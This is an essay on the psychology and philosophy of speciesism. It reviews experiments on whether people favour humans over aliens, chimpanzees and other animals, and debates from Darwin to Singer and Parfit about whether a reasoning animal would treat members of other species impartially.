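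Caviola and colleagues write that flipping a coin was the most common answer in every case. But in their table, when a human had to choose between a human and an Atlan, 55.8 per cent favoured the human and 43.2 per cent favoured a coin flip. This exception is not very important, because when the same 104 people considered a human and a Bredlan, slightly more favoured the coin flip. The two questions differed only in which alien needed help, and a net change of eight people separates the results. The safest conclusion is that people were about evenly divided over whether a human should favour a human over an equally intelligent alien.

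All the participants in the six experiments were Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They answered questions about situations that nobody has faced, and Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have given answers they thought would make them look good. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing one rescuer with another than for estimating what most people in the world believe.

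The researchers compare relativism to patriotism because an American who says "America first" can accept that a French person will say "France first". They also cite an experiment in which a significant number of people said they would save their own pet before a foreign tourist. The reasoning dog makes the same kind of choice when it treats its human before a strange dog.

### Minds, helping and harming

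People might put humans first because humans usually have more advanced minds. To test this, Caviola and colleagues asked 250 participants whether a life-saving medicine should go to a human with severe cognitive impairments or a chimpanzee with greater mental capacities. Of the participants, 66 per cent chose the human and 13.6 per cent chose the chimpanzee. A similar experiment included chimpanzees with human or even superhuman intelligence. When the chimpanzee had the more advanced mind, 53.3 per cent still favoured the human and 28.9 per cent favoured the chimpanzee.

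People may also judge individuals by the minds typical of their species, as Carl Cohen's view that "the issue is one of kind" suggests. In an experiment with 559 participants, one group read that Atlans typically had advanced minds, and another that they typically had basic ones. Each species had a few exceptions, so the researchers could vary an individual's mind independently of its species' norm. On average over four choices, 55.1 per cent put the human before the Atlan when Atlans typically had advanced minds, and 60.2 per cent did when they typically had basic ones. This difference was small enough to be due to chance.

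The individual's own mind made a difference. When people chose between an Atlan with an advanced mind and a human with a basic one, their average answer was close to flipping a coin. Cohen could still be right that an individual's kind matters morally, but his argument does not seem to describe how most people think.

A third group in this experiment read about monkeys instead of Atlans, and 85.3 per cent of them put the human first. Loyalty to our own species can't explain why monkeys did worse than Atlans, since neither are human. Another experiment, with 249 participants, compared the two again and also asked about harm:

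| | Atlan | Monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Would help a human first | 63.3% | 81.8% |
| Would harm the non-human to help a human | 35.1% | 57% |

Participants thought typical Atlans and monkeys had similar mental capacities but saw monkeys as much more animal-like. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may have a specific bias against animals, though they call this finding exploratory. Alternatively, people may find it harder to imagine a very intelligent monkey than a very intelligent alien.

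The participants' answers partly fit McMahan's view that special relations affect our reasons to help more than our reasons not to harm. Fewer would harm a non-human for a human's sake than would help the human first. But refusing to harm meant doing nothing, while the helping question offered a choice between two acts, so some people may have refused only because they were reluctant to act. More than half would still have harmed the monkey, which the comparison with family loyalty can't justify.

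### Children and sinking boats

Children put humans first less often than adults do. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 adults to imagine two sinking boats carrying different numbers of people, dogs or pigs, and to choose which one to save. Given a choice between one person and 100 dogs, 71 per cent of the children saved the dogs. Most of the children also saved ten pigs over one person. Nearly all the adults saved the person, even when the other boat held 100 animals.

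The researchers excluded children who failed control questions about saving one person or ten worms, and one person or ten plates, so the rest weren't simply choosing the larger number. Since children might just like dogs, the researchers asked 61 children and 64 adults in a second experiment what a character called Mr X, "who always does the right thing", would do. The children again put humans first less often than the adults did.

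*Children Value Animals More Than Adults Do* (Paruzel-Czachura et al., 2024) reports the same difference in Poland with dogs and chimpanzees, both when participants had to prevent harm and when they handed out snacks. Children and adults alike favoured humans more strongly over chimpanzees than over dogs, although chimpanzees are much more closely related to us. In a British study, *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age*, children aged 9 to 11 thought eating animals was less acceptable than adults did, and were more likely to class farm animals as pets than as food.

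These results could mean that children care less about species or that they care less about intelligence. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) tested these explanations separately, using a story about a magical snowfall that had made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less so. All of them could feel the same pain. The participants were 58 children and 64 adults in the United States, and 94 children and 91 adults in Spain. In both countries, children put people before monkeys less often than adults did, whatever the individuals' intelligence, though the difference was not statistically significant among Americans choosing between a clever monkey and a less clever person. American adults also tended to save the cleverer of two people or two monkeys, while American children showed no significant preference. So adults seem to give more weight than children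 to species, and perhaps to intelligence too.

*The developmental origins of moral concern* reports that older children were less willing to exclude anything completely, although the total amount of concern did not change with age. So children don't simply start out caring about everything and then narrow their concern. *How Do Children Value Animals?*, a review of this research, concludes that the moral standing children give to animals falls from late childhood onwards. Both could be true if older children care at least a little about more kinds of being, but with bigger differences in how much they care about each.

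Most people in the United States, Poland and Spain eat meat. The Association for Psychological Science quotes Wilks and a colleague as saying that such a strong priority for humans might be less common where more people are vegetarian. A much wider study by Neldner and colleagues (2026) found that children and adults in 15 countries believe that human minds are unique. It included more than 1,000 children, according to idw, a German science news service. But it measured beliefs about what animals can think and feel, not choices about whom to save, and people with similar beliefs can choose differently. The American children who saved the dogs had much the same view of dogs' and humans' minds as the adults who saved the person.

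### Is ours a speciesist world?

Some philosophers doubt that even adults discriminate by species. Shelly Kagan points out that hardly anyone thinks Superman's death would matter less because he isn't human. He concludes that people care about whether someone is or could have been a person, not about their species. Jaquet replies in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really* (2025) that over half of the participants who read about Atlans would save the human first, and only about a third would flip a coin.

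Jaquet also says that 85 per cent of participants favoured a human over a member of a newly discovered ape species with similar mental abilities. But they read about monkeys, and the figure is an average that includes choices between individuals with unequal mental abilities.

The Atlan results are only a partial answer to Kagan. A human who saves a human before an Atlan may be acting out of loyalty, without thinking that the Atlan's life matters less. To find out how people rank the two, we have to ask what an outsider should do. When the outsider was an Atlan choosing between a human and a Bredlan, 71.8 per cent thought the Atlan should flip a coin. Kagan may therefore be right that most people wouldn't rank Superman below a human, even if many would save the human first.

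Jaquet rejects another suggestion, which he takes from the philosopher Stijn Bruers, that people use species only as a quick way of telling who has an advanced mind. He imagines glasses that make anyone with such a mind glow. If people cared only about minds, they would buy the glasses and start treating humans who did not glow as badly as they now treat pigs. He does not believe they would do this, and the experiments support his view, because most participants still favoured the human over a chimpanzee when they knew the two had equal minds. He thinks people mention intelligence mainly to justify a preference they already have.

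### The argument from tribalism

Even if most people put humans first, they could be wrong. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* distinguishes the claim that species influences our judgements, which psychologists can test, from Singer's claim that species doesn't justify those judgements. Caviola, in *The Psychology of Speciesism*, likewise calls his research "purely descriptive". He adds that people who score higher on a speciesism scale also tend to be more racist, sexist and homophobic, which might make us question whether speciesism is acceptable.

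Jaquet, in *Speciesism and Tribalism*, uses the psychology of prejudice to argue that our belief in the greater importance of humans is unjustified. He says that its main support is intuition. The American judge Richard Posner, for example, called his own reaction "a moral intuition deeper than any reason that could be given for it". Jaquet's argument is roughly this:

1. The belief that humans matter more than animals comes largely from tribalism, our tendency to favour members of our own group.
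2. Tribalism is an unreliable source of moral beliefs.
3. So the belief is unjustified, at least to the extent that it comes from tribalism.

To support the first premise, Jaquet cites evidence that people discriminate between groups of almost any kind, including ones that experimenters create at random. We also seem to see animals as outsiders. In one experiment, British participants matched words such as "pet" and "wild" with French names more often than with English ones. To support the second premise, he argues that tribalism evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth and has produced many false beliefs, including racist ones.

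Jaquet compares the belief to a hallucination. Pam comes home after a night out and sees a kangaroo at her kitchen table, then remembers that she has eaten mushrooms that make people hallucinate marsupials. She should stop trusting her eyes, but this doesn't prove that there is no kangaroo. Similarly, he accepts that his argument does not show that humans and animals matter equally. To conclude that speciesism is wrong, he relies on two other intuitions: that we shouldn't treat peaceful, intelligent aliens as we treat animals, and that merely biological differences don't matter morally.

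### Can a belief survive its origins?

A belief with a disreputable origin can still be well supported. Evolution presumably also influenced parents' belief that they owe more to their own children, but few people think that belief is mistaken. Jaquet replies that it comes from attachment to relatives, while tribalism binds together large groups of strangers. He adds that beliefs about special duties to family and friends may also be unjustified. Many people would reject that conclusion, so his first reply is more promising.

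But that reply works only if loyalty to large groups is generally unreliable. Racism is strong evidence that it often goes wrong. A defender of species loyalty could point instead to people who think they owe something to their compatriots, or to the solidarity among members of an oppressed race that McMahan accepts. We can't tell how often tribalism misleads us without knowing which group loyalties are justified, and the two sides disagree about that. Jaquet's argument is therefore most damaging to people like Posner, who support their belief only with the intuition itself. Someone with an independent reason to think that species matters can accept everything Jaquet says about tribalism.

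The experiments with children also raise a difficulty for Jaquet's first premise. He cites evidence that even infants prefer members of their own group, but a strong priority for humans seems to develop much later. Perhaps children first have to learn that species is a group that matters, just as the fostered rats learned from their companions which strain to help. Wilks and colleagues suggest that children may acquire the belief as they discover how people use animals. This fits another of Jaquet's explanations, that people who love animals but eat them ease their discomfort by deciding that animals don't matter much. A belief with that origin would be no more trustworthy than one that came from tribalism.

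His argument is also less effective against relativism, because it targets the belief that humans matter more, which a relativist need not hold. Participants who thought an Atlan should help an Atlan before a Bredlan were not favouring their own group, and 40.1 per cent wanted an Atlan to help its own kind even at a human's expense. Caviola and colleagues speculate that relativism may still grow out of group favouritism, and that people accept other species' loyalty partly to appear fair. But these participants applied the principle even when it counted against humans. Showing that they were wrong would require an argument that sharing a species gives an Atlan no reason to help another Atlan, and evidence of human prejudice does not establish that.

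## Whether reasoning would lead an animal to impartiality

No experiment can show what a chimpanzee would decide if it could reason, though people can hold views about what it ought to do without knowing this. Biologists and philosophers have argued over similar imaginary animals since 1871. Some think a reasoning animal would keep the loyalties evolution gave it and merely get better at defending them. Others think reasoning would push any social animal towards giving equal weight to similar interests.

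### Darwin's bees

Darwin, in *Descent of Man* (1871), argued that any animal with strong social instincts would "inevitably acquire a moral sense" once its intellect was about as developed as ours. Social instincts make an animal enjoy the company of its fellows and want to help them. If it also had a good memory, it would sometimes remember eating when it was hungry instead of helping. By then the hunger would be gone and hard to recall, but the wish to help would remain, so the animal would feel dissatisfied with what it had done. Once it could talk, it would also learn what the others expected of it, and habit would make it readier to comply. Hale (2021), in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics*, stresses that on this account morality starts from concern for others, especially between parents and offspring, not from self-interest.

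Darwin did not expect every such animal to develop our conscience. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", as worker bees do. Mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

The Irish writer Frances Power Cobbe protested in 1872 that this turned the principles of social duty upside down. She wrote that Darwin's theory, if people ever came to accept it, would sound "the knell of the virtue of mankind". Henry Sidgwick was calmer, and felt sure that "a superior bee" would aspire to a milder solution to the problem of population.

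Darwin answered Cobbe and Sidgwick in a note to his second edition (1874). He took Cobbe to mean that the bees' social duty would harm individuals, and replied that she had overlooked that bees acquired their instincts for the good of the community. He replied to Sidgwick that many human societies had dealt with the same problem by methods that included killing baby girls, so he doubted that the bee's solution would be any milder.

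Darwin's reply to Sidgwick shows that the ability to reason does not guarantee mildness. Reasoning may still make a difference, since many societies that once practised infanticide came to condemn it. His reply to Cobbe seems to miss part of her worry. If killing brothers serves the hive, that explains why bees might feel bound to do it, but it does not settle whether it could really be their duty.

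The example also concerns only duties inside the hive. Sidgwick's superior bee might spare her brothers and still see nothing wrong with robbing another hive. Darwin says that the social feelings of animals do not extend to their whole species, but only to "those of the same association". That association can include other species. He describes a dog that never passed a sick cat, the dog's great friend, without giving her a few licks. He also describes a small monkey at the Zoological Gardens that bit and screamed at a baboon it dreaded, which gave their keeper time to escape. So Darwin's reasoning animals would start out loyal to their companions, whatever their species.

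It is less clear whether they would stop there. In another passage, which Singer (1981) quotes in *The Expanding Circle*, Darwin says that social instincts, with the help of "active intellectual powers" and habit, "naturally lead to the golden rule". A worker bee who followed that rule could hardly think it her duty to kill her brothers. Darwin therefore left open the possibility that an animal's instincts might settle what it thinks right, and the possibility that its intellect might gradually change that view.

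### A different morality for each species

The philosopher Michael Ruse and the biologist E. O. Wilson defended the first possibility in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986). They argued that our moral beliefs come from what they call epigenetic rules, which are inherited biases in how a mind develops. One such bias affects how we divide up colours. Researchers taught invented colour words to two groups of volunteers from the Dani of New Guinea, who had very few of their own. The group whose words matched blue, green, yellow and red learned them about twice as fast as the group whose words fell between those colours.

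Ruse and Wilson's main moral example is incest. Researchers found in Israeli kibbutzim that children who grow up in close contact before the age of about six rarely feel sexually attracted to each other later, even if they are unrelated. Ruse and Wilson think that this inhibition evolved because inbreeding harms offspring, and that it led people to condemn incest. They explain the rest of morality in a similar way, arguing that we cooperate better if we believe in an objective morality that binds everyone, so our genes lead us to believe in one. *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics* (Ruse 2009) opens with their 1985 description of ethics as "an illusion put in place by natural selection".

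If Ruse and Wilson are right, another intelligent species would probably start from different moral premises and might sincerely approve of cannibalism, parricide and the love of darkness and decay. Elsewhere Wilson imagined a learned termite who proclaims that the love of darkness, the sanctity of the caste system and the evil of personal rights are self-evident and universal. The termite is as certain of its views as we are of ours, so if we don't count its certainty as evidence, we may have to discount our own. Ruse and Wilson conclude that "no abstract moral principles exist outside the particular nature of individual species".

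Ruse and Wilson think that morality varies with species because the members of a species share inherited biases. On this view, a reasoning chimpanzee would have a chimpanzee's morality, but it would not necessarily put chimpanzees first, because the biases they describe favour relatives and partners who return help. All humans may have inherited a tendency to favour their own families, for example, and this tendency sets them against one another whenever families compete.

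Ruse and Wilson also argue that objective moral truths would be redundant, since we would think as we do about right and wrong even if there were none. But evolution can also explain why animals count. Singer repeats a report that if four hunters go into a thicket and only three come out, baboons keep away, although larger numbers fool them. People who can count a little may learn to add, divide and measure, and go on from there to square roots and irrational numbers. Counting began because it was useful, but nobody concludes from this that seven is a prime number only for humans. If morality resembles arithmetic in this respect, species with different instincts could reason their way to some of the same conclusions, but they could not if it is more like taste in food. We cannot tell which of these is right just from knowing where our moral feelings came from.

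Such an account would not make the chimpanzee's decision for it either. If we told the chimpanzee everything about its inherited biases and predicted that it would treat the chimpanzee stranger, it would still have to decide what to do, like McDowell's rational wolf. Singer points out that a prediction about your own choice is just one more fact to consider, and that you can prove it wrong by choosing differently.

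### Singer's escalator

Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that leads upwards and out of sight. Once we step on, we cannot choose how far we go, even if we meant to go only a little way. His example is the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who came across a copy of Euclid open at the 47th theorem and swore it was impossible. Hobbes read the proof, then the earlier proofs it relied on, and accepted the theorem.

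Singer thinks that moral reasoning could carry social animals along in much the same way:

1. Social animals help their relatives and those that help them. They respond to one another's behaviour with friendly licks or angry growls.
2. Once they can think and talk, they can ask one another for reasons. Someone who takes other people's nuts but lets nobody take hers has to say why the two cases are different.
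3. Her reason must be one that the whole group can accept, so it can't be merely that she benefits. She might say that she deserves more nuts because she is a great warrior. She must then grant as many to anyone who fights as well, and accept fewer when her own skill declines.
4. Members of the group come to see that, from the point of view of the group, their own interests matter no more than the similar interests of other members.
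5. They can then ask why their group should matter more than other groups. "Because it is ours" is no better an answer than "because it is mine".
6. They can ask the same about their species. The only boundary that isn't arbitrary is the one between creatures that can feel and things that cannot.

Singer expects the standards of rational, social beings, not only humans, to tend towards impartiality "whether on earth or in some remote galaxy". He allows that the forces holding them back could be stronger or weaker than those acting on humans.

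As evidence, he points to human history. Plato argued that Greeks at war should not enslave other Greeks or destroy their houses, but could do both to foreigners. Many parts of Europe once confiscated the property of foreigners who died there. France abolished this practice in 1790 in the name of human brotherhood. A few years later, Napoleon's code limited the benefit to people from countries that gave foreigners the same rights, and France removed that restriction in 1819.

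These examples also fit theories other than Singer's. Edward Westermarck, a Finnish philosopher, thought moral concern had spread because communities grew larger and people's sympathies grew with them. Singer accepts that this was part of the cause. If it was the main cause, a chimpanzee that reasoned well but met humans only as hunters might never extend its concern to them.

### Three places to get off

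Singer himself asks why reasoning should take anyone beyond their own group. His example is the Bible, which allowed the Israelites to keep foreigners as slaves but not fellow Israelites. He says someone could recommend this rule disinterestedly to Israelites, but hardly to Canaanites. He answers that we would be inconsistent if we rejected "it benefits me" as a justification but accepted "it benefits my society".

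But if an animal gives reasons only to those it lives with, "it benefits me" fails because the others get nothing, while "it benefits us" may satisfy everyone listening. A chimpanzee that stopped there would contradict itself only if it also believed that it owed outsiders a justification. Singer's argument depends on that belief but does not establish it. Even so, the chimpanzee would be favouring its community rather than its species.

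A reasoning dog would live with people, so they would be among those asking it for reasons. They would be unlikely to accept "he's only a human" as a reason to disregard someone, but they might well accept "it's only a dog we've never met".

Perhaps a reasoning animal must justify its actions to everyone who can ask it to, but to no one else. A reasoning chimpanzee would then have to justify itself to human strangers, but not to newborn babies or ordinary chimpanzees. If it had to choose between treating a sick adult human and a sick ordinary chimpanzee, this might lead it to treat the human.

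Singer would go on to include every creature that can feel. He uses a test suggested by the American philosopher C. I. Lewis and revived by R. M. Hare, in which you imagine living the lives of everyone your decision affects and ask which decision you would prefer. You can imagine having an ordinary chimpanzee's headache, even though the chimpanzee could never ask you to. If you try to imagine being a tree being cut down, you get "a perfect blank". But the reasoning chimpanzee will follow this test only if it already accepts that everyone affected counts, including those who can't complain.

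Nozick's view that every species may favour its own is the hardest to rule out as a point where an animal's reasoning might stop short of impartiality between species. A chimpanzee could defend this view openly to humans. Singer allows something similar among people. He says that moral systems everywhere recognise special duties to relatives and neighbours, but within an impartial framework, because each person must see their duties to their own relatives as no more important than other people's duties to theirs. Someone who holds Nozick's view can likewise say that humans' duties to humans are no more important than chimpanzees' duties to chimpanzees.

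In 1981 Singer thought he could show that equal consideration of interests was the only rational basis for ethics. He considered three ways someone might defend a different rule. If the rule serves everyone's interests, he argued, then equal consideration is the basic principle and the rule is only a means to it. If its supporters simply prefer it, we should weigh their preference along with everyone else's. If they believe it is true independently of anyone's interests, they are relying on a kind of truth that Singer found too mysterious to believe in.

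He withdrew this argument in an afterword to the 2011 edition. He had come to see that "my interests are no more important than yours" is itself a moral claim. If no moral claims are true, this one is just another preference, and nobody has to accept it. He also conceded that someone might think it always wrong to push a stranger to his death, even to save several others. This person need not give extra importance to their own interests, and their rule is universalizable. The same seems true of a chimpanzee that accepts Nozick's permission.

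Singer now appeals to Sidgwick's view that reason can grasp some moral truths directly, much as it grasps the axioms of mathematics. If one of those truths is that everyone's good matters equally, a chimpanzee that rejected it would be mistaken. Nozick could have replied that his own principle was another such truth. The argument would then shift from where reasoning leads an animal that starts by sharing food to which principles are self-evident.

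### Reasoners who do not care

Kant argued in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that the moral law binds every rational being. He reasoned that a moral law must bind us whatever we happen to want, so it has to come from reason itself and can't depend on anything peculiar to human nature. His test for whether you may act on a principle is whether you could will that everyone act on it. He thought that a prosperous man who prefers not to help others in trouble could not will a world in which nobody helped anyone, because the man might one day need help himself.

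A reasoning chimpanzee could apply Kant's universal law test to the principle "I will help only my own species". If every rational being followed it, no human vet would treat a chimpanzee. A chimpanzee in a sanctuary could hardly will this outcome, but a healthy one deep in a forest might accept the risk. A Kantian would have to explain why it should not. Kant also gave animals no claims under the moral law, so the reasoning chimpanzee would have no direct duty to a sick chimpanzee that could not reason.

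As Singer notes, Kant thought that reason requires us to act purely from duty, even though he conceded that perhaps nobody ever had. So even if Kant's law applies to the chimpanzee, we can't infer that the chimpanzee will follow it.

David Hume wrote in 1739 that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". On this view, the chimpanzee can learn by reasoning that the human is in pain and that the dose would relieve him, but this won't move it to act unless it already cares about him or about something else that his pain affects. *Is There a Science of Morality* (2023) describes the worry behind Hume's view, which is that we might know all the relevant facts about other people, and understand our own interests perfectly, without taking those facts as reasons to act. If so, the idea of duties that we can't escape by adopting different aims is "a fairy tale".

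Singer thinks Hume was at least partly right. Some swindlers reason brilliantly, but only for selfish ends. When Singer was writing, 94 per cent of people in Britain did not give blood, and many of them must have reasoned as well as the donors. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg held that people need to reason well to reach the higher stages of moral development, but a few studies found no link between how well people reason about morality and how generously they act. Singer called Kohlberg's theory an interesting speculation.

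Singer argues, however, that reasoning can create new desires. People built cars for transport, then discovered that they enjoyed driving. Similarly, people who begin to reason impartially to satisfy others may come to want to live by their conclusions. Singer cites the psychologist Leon Festinger, who thought that people try to get rid of inconsistencies in their beliefs much as they try to get rid of hunger.

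If Singer is right about this, the prediction depends partly on the animal's psychology. A chimpanzee might reason well but not be bothered by inconsistency. Even if it were bothered, it might respond as people often do, by adopting a convenient false belief or losing interest in the subject. A chimpanzee that has always said it cares only about its own community has no inconsistency to resolve.

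Singer offers contraception as proof that reasoning beings can defeat the purposes of their genes. But he acknowledges that contraception still serves a desire that evolution gave us. Concern for strangers might be harder to achieve if there is no such desire to build on. He also argues that evolution might not have eliminated this concern, because the ability to reason is so useful that selection would preserve it even if it sometimes led people to help strangers to their own disadvantage. This explanation works only if the ability to reason comes with an appreciation of why strangers matter. The example of the swindlers suggests that people who can reason may still be unwilling to act on that appreciation.

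Derek Parfit answered Hume by distinguishing between having a reason to do something and wanting to do it. In Singer's example, a man about to spend a month on an island without a dentist feels a toothache coming on. He doesn't want to see a dentist today, and the thought of next week's agony doesn't move him, but he still has a reason to see one. A follower of Hume could accept this and reply that the agony will be the man's own, so Parfit, like Korsgaard, still has to get from one's own pain to everyone else's. If the chimpanzee can have a reason to relieve a human's pain without wanting to, that reason will not help us predict what it does.

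### Can evolution discredit one side?

If a chimpanzee could be consistent either way, we might compare where the two beliefs come from. In 2006 the American philosopher Sharon Street argued that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what we value. She used this to challenge moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. If selection didn't tend to produce true moral beliefs, most of ours are probably unjustified. If it did, realists need to explain how the truth of a moral belief helped anyone survive. Street concludes that we should reject realism, and that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value things. If she is right, a chimpanzee that still didn't care about human strangers after the fullest reflection would not be making a mistake.

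De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, reply that evolution discredits some moral beliefs but not others. Hamilton's rule explains why animals favour their relatives, so it may also explain why we think we may favour ours. It does not explain the belief that one individual's good matters no more than another's, which de Lazari-Radek and Singer call universal benevolence. They think we reach this belief through a general ability to reason, which evolved because it was useful in other ways. They also draw on Sidgwick's answer to Darwin, which is that Darwin's example of the bees may make us doubt our ordinary rules about how to treat brothers and daughters, but not an abstract principle that applies to everyone.

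Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, accepts all this for the sake of argument but objects that it is incomplete. Universal benevolence requires giving everyone's good equal weight, but it doesn't specify what is good for anyone. To apply it to the two strangers, the chimpanzee must also believe that pain is bad. Evolution can easily explain that belief because, as Street observes, an animal that enjoyed breaking its bones would leave few descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that pain is bad, so the chimpanzee would know that it should be impartial but not what is good or bad for the strangers.

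De Lazari-Radek and Singer might reply that careful thought independently confirms that pain is bad, but Kahane points out that many people would say the same about favouring their families. Or they might say that we are entitled to rely on our deepest convictions even when evolution can explain them, but partialists could say that too. Kahane concludes that the argument either fails to undermine partiality or also undermines the belief that suffering is bad. He seems right that evolution alone can't give us a reason to reject one belief and keep the other. Anyone who thinks that one survives reflection better would have to show this by examining the beliefs themselves.

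Crisp (2025) makes a similar point about self-evidence. Sidgwick thought it was certainly not self-evident that we owe more to our own children than to other children whose happiness depends equally on us. Crisp suspects that the vast majority of rational people would disagree. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also appeal to thinkers in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism who seem to have arrived independently at universal benevolence. Crisp objects that most of these traditions base our duties on roles or reciprocity, and that they widely accept some self-love.

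Even so, Crisp has moved towards the impartial side. He imagines two planets with rational inhabitants, one where they are prepared to give up good things for no reason and another where they give no extra weight to their own good. He finds it easier to doubt the rationality of the first group. This suggests that a chimpanzee could be impartial without being irrational, but not that reasoning would make it impartial.

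The debate is mostly about favouring oneself and one's family, and it applies less directly to species. Richard Dawkins, whom Singer quotes, thought that universal love and "the welfare of the species as a whole" made equally little evolutionary sense. If a belief is more credible because natural selection can't easily explain it, loyalty to one's species gains as much credibility as universal benevolence does. To discredit species loyalty in humans, Jaquet has to argue that it grew out of tribalism. That would be harder to argue about a chimpanzee that had no such loyalty until it learned about species from zoology.

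### What de Waal's apes lack

Frans de Waal's work with primates gives some idea of where a reasoning chimpanzee would start. In one case that Singer describes, a female chimpanzee called Puist helped a male, Luit, drive off another chimpanzee, Nikkie, who had attacked him. When Nikkie later attacked Puist, she beckoned to Luit, but he did nothing. As soon as the attack was over, she turned on Luit in a fury. De Waal commented that if she was angry because Luit had not returned her help, chimpanzees may apply the same sense of justice to favours as humans do. He also found that capuchin monkeys often refuse their usual food pellet if they see a neighbour get a grape for the same task.

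In *Primates and Philosophers* (2006), de Waal argued that human morality grew out of reactions like these and is not a thin layer over a selfish nature. He thought apes also show some concern for their community, as when a female brings two rival males together after a fight, but he did not think they make impartial judgments. Puist was angry about what Luit had done to her. To judge impartially, she would have to think about how anyone in her position should be treated, and be able to get angry when Luit let down a chimpanzee she disliked. De Waal also believed that human concern starts with the family and the community, and reaches outsiders only when those closer to us are secure.

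In his reply in the same book, Singer agreed that our social feelings come from our primate ancestors. But he argued that impartial judgment comes from our ability to reason, and that it often conflicts with those feelings. He also thought that once we can judge impartially, we have no good reason to leave animals out.

De Waal and Singer largely agree about what apes can do. They disagree about how impartial an animal should be once it can judge impartially, and observing apes that lack this ability can't settle that. The reasoning chimpanzee is assumed to have the ability, but de Waal's work suggests that it would start from favours, grudges and the peace of its own community.

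### What each prediction has to add

Singer's prediction that the chimpanzee would draw lots between the two strangers requires more than the assumption that it can reason. The chimpanzee must also think that it owes a justification to everyone its choice affects, including those who can't ask for one. It must refuse to count "she is a chimpanzee" as a reason, even if it would accept "he is a human" from a human. And it must care enough about its conclusion to act on it.

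To predict whether reasoning would make a chimpanzee impartial, a follower of Hume needs to know what the chimpanzee already cares about and what it could come to care about if it thought more. The prediction depends almost entirely on the animal's history, and its species matters only because it affects whom the animal is likely to have lived with.

Anyone who predicts that it would treat the other chimpanzee because they share a species has to assume that its concern would spread beyond its community but stop at the edge of the species. Darwin's bees and Wilson's termite are not models for this, since they are loyal to a colony rather than a species. Persecution by humans might unite chimpanzees against us, or the chimpanzee might come to believe that sharing a species matters in itself. But it would have extended its concern to a stranger because the stranger was like it in some way, and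 it would then have to explain why being a chimpanzee was the likeness that counted, when the human was also like it in being able to reason and in being in pain.

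## What reasoners of different species could agree on

Reasoning chimpanzees, humans, dogs and gorillas might find no good explanation of why species matters and still favour their own kinds. But they could notice that this sometimes leaves all of them worse off. Each would then have a reason to make agreements with the others, even if it cared nothing about their pain.

### When both sides lose by favouring their own

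In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes two parents who can't communicate. Each can either save their own child from some harm or save the other's child from a somewhat greater one. If both save their own, both children suffer the greater harm.

Species loyalty can have the same result. Suppose a chimpanzee and a human each own one dose of medicine. Each dose would spare a member of its owner's species one hour of pain, or a member of the other species two hours. They have to choose whom to treat at the same time, and neither can influence the other.

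| | Human treats a human | Human treats a chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee treats a chimpanzee | Chimpanzees spared 1 hour, humans 1 | Chimpanzees spared 3 hours, humans 0 |
| Chimpanzee treats a human | Chimpanzees spared 0 hours, humans 3 | Chimpanzees spared 2 hours, humans 2 |

If the human treats a human, the chimpanzee can get its own kind one hour of relief by treating a chimpanzee, and none by treating a human. If the human treats a chimpanzee, chimpanzees get three hours if the chimpanzee also treats one, and two if it treats a human. So whatever the human does, chimpanzees get one more hour if the chimpanzee favours them. The human can reason the same way about humans. Both therefore favour their own kind, and each kind gets one hour of relief instead of the two it would have had if each had treated the other's kind.

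Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, they achieve the aims it gives each of them less well than if nobody had followed it. The chimpanzee and the human each did the best they could for their own kind given what the other did, so neither miscalculated. The problem doesn't depend on counting everyone's pain equally, because a chimpanzee that counts only the hours chimpanzees are spared will still prefer two hours to one.

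A duty to put one's own species first is self-defeating in this case. Nozick's principle only permits favouring one's own species, so the chimpanzee and the human could help each other instead. But if both favour their own species, they end up with the worse result.

The trap also arises only when partiality is strong enough. If the chimpanzee gives relief for its own kind a weight of *w*, it compares *w* × 1 with 2 and favours chimpanzees only if *w* is above 2. With a weight of 1.5, it would treat the human without any agreement. More generally, if each dose would spare the owner's kind *a* hours and the other kind *b*, each owner favours its own kind when *w* is greater than *b*/*a*, and both lose by doing so when *b* is greater than *a*. If the medicine worked better on the owner's kind, they would have nothing to gain from a swap.

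Someone could reply that loyalty is about what we ourselves do for our own kind, not how well they fare overall. Parfit agrees that parents may want to give their children some things personally. But a chimpanzee in pain would presumably rather have two hours of relief from a human than one hour from another chimpanzee.

Parfit thinks that when ordinary morality defeats itself in this way, we should revise it, and that ideally we should all do what best achieves the aims of each. An egoist can resist the equivalent argument by saying that his theory is about what is rational for each individual and was never meant as a code for everyone. This reply is harder to make about morality, because most people think morality should guide how we all act. A defender of duties to one's species would therefore have to add an exception requiring both sides to help each other when both would otherwise lose.

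### What a bargain requires

If the chimpanzee and the human could talk, each could promise to help the other's kind if the other promised the same. The chimpanzee's loyalty to chimpanzees would be a reason to make this promise but also a reason to break it, because chimpanzees would be spared three hours if only the human kept her word. Each side therefore needs some assurance about the other, such as a reputation for honesty or a penalty for cheating. Regular meetings would also help, since a chimpanzee that cheated this week might get no help next week.

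Agreement gets harder with more species. Suppose five reasoning species fish the same lake. Each species that cuts its catch gives up two meals a day, but the stocks recover enough to provide all five, itself included, with one more meal a day each. If all five cut their catches, each is three meals a day better off than if none had. But any one of them could gain another meal a day by going back to fishing freely. Parfit suggests that in such cases each should do its share if it believes that enough others will do theirs for the contributors to come out ahead. In this example, the contributors come out ahead if at least three species cut their catches.

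A bargain also requires each side to have something the other wants. We can see this by changing what the chimpanzee has to offer while keeping the human's dose the same.

| What the chimpanzee has | Both favour their own | Both help the other |
|---|---|---|
| A dose that would spare a human 2 hours | Humans 1, chimpanzees 1 | Humans 2, chimpanzees 2 |
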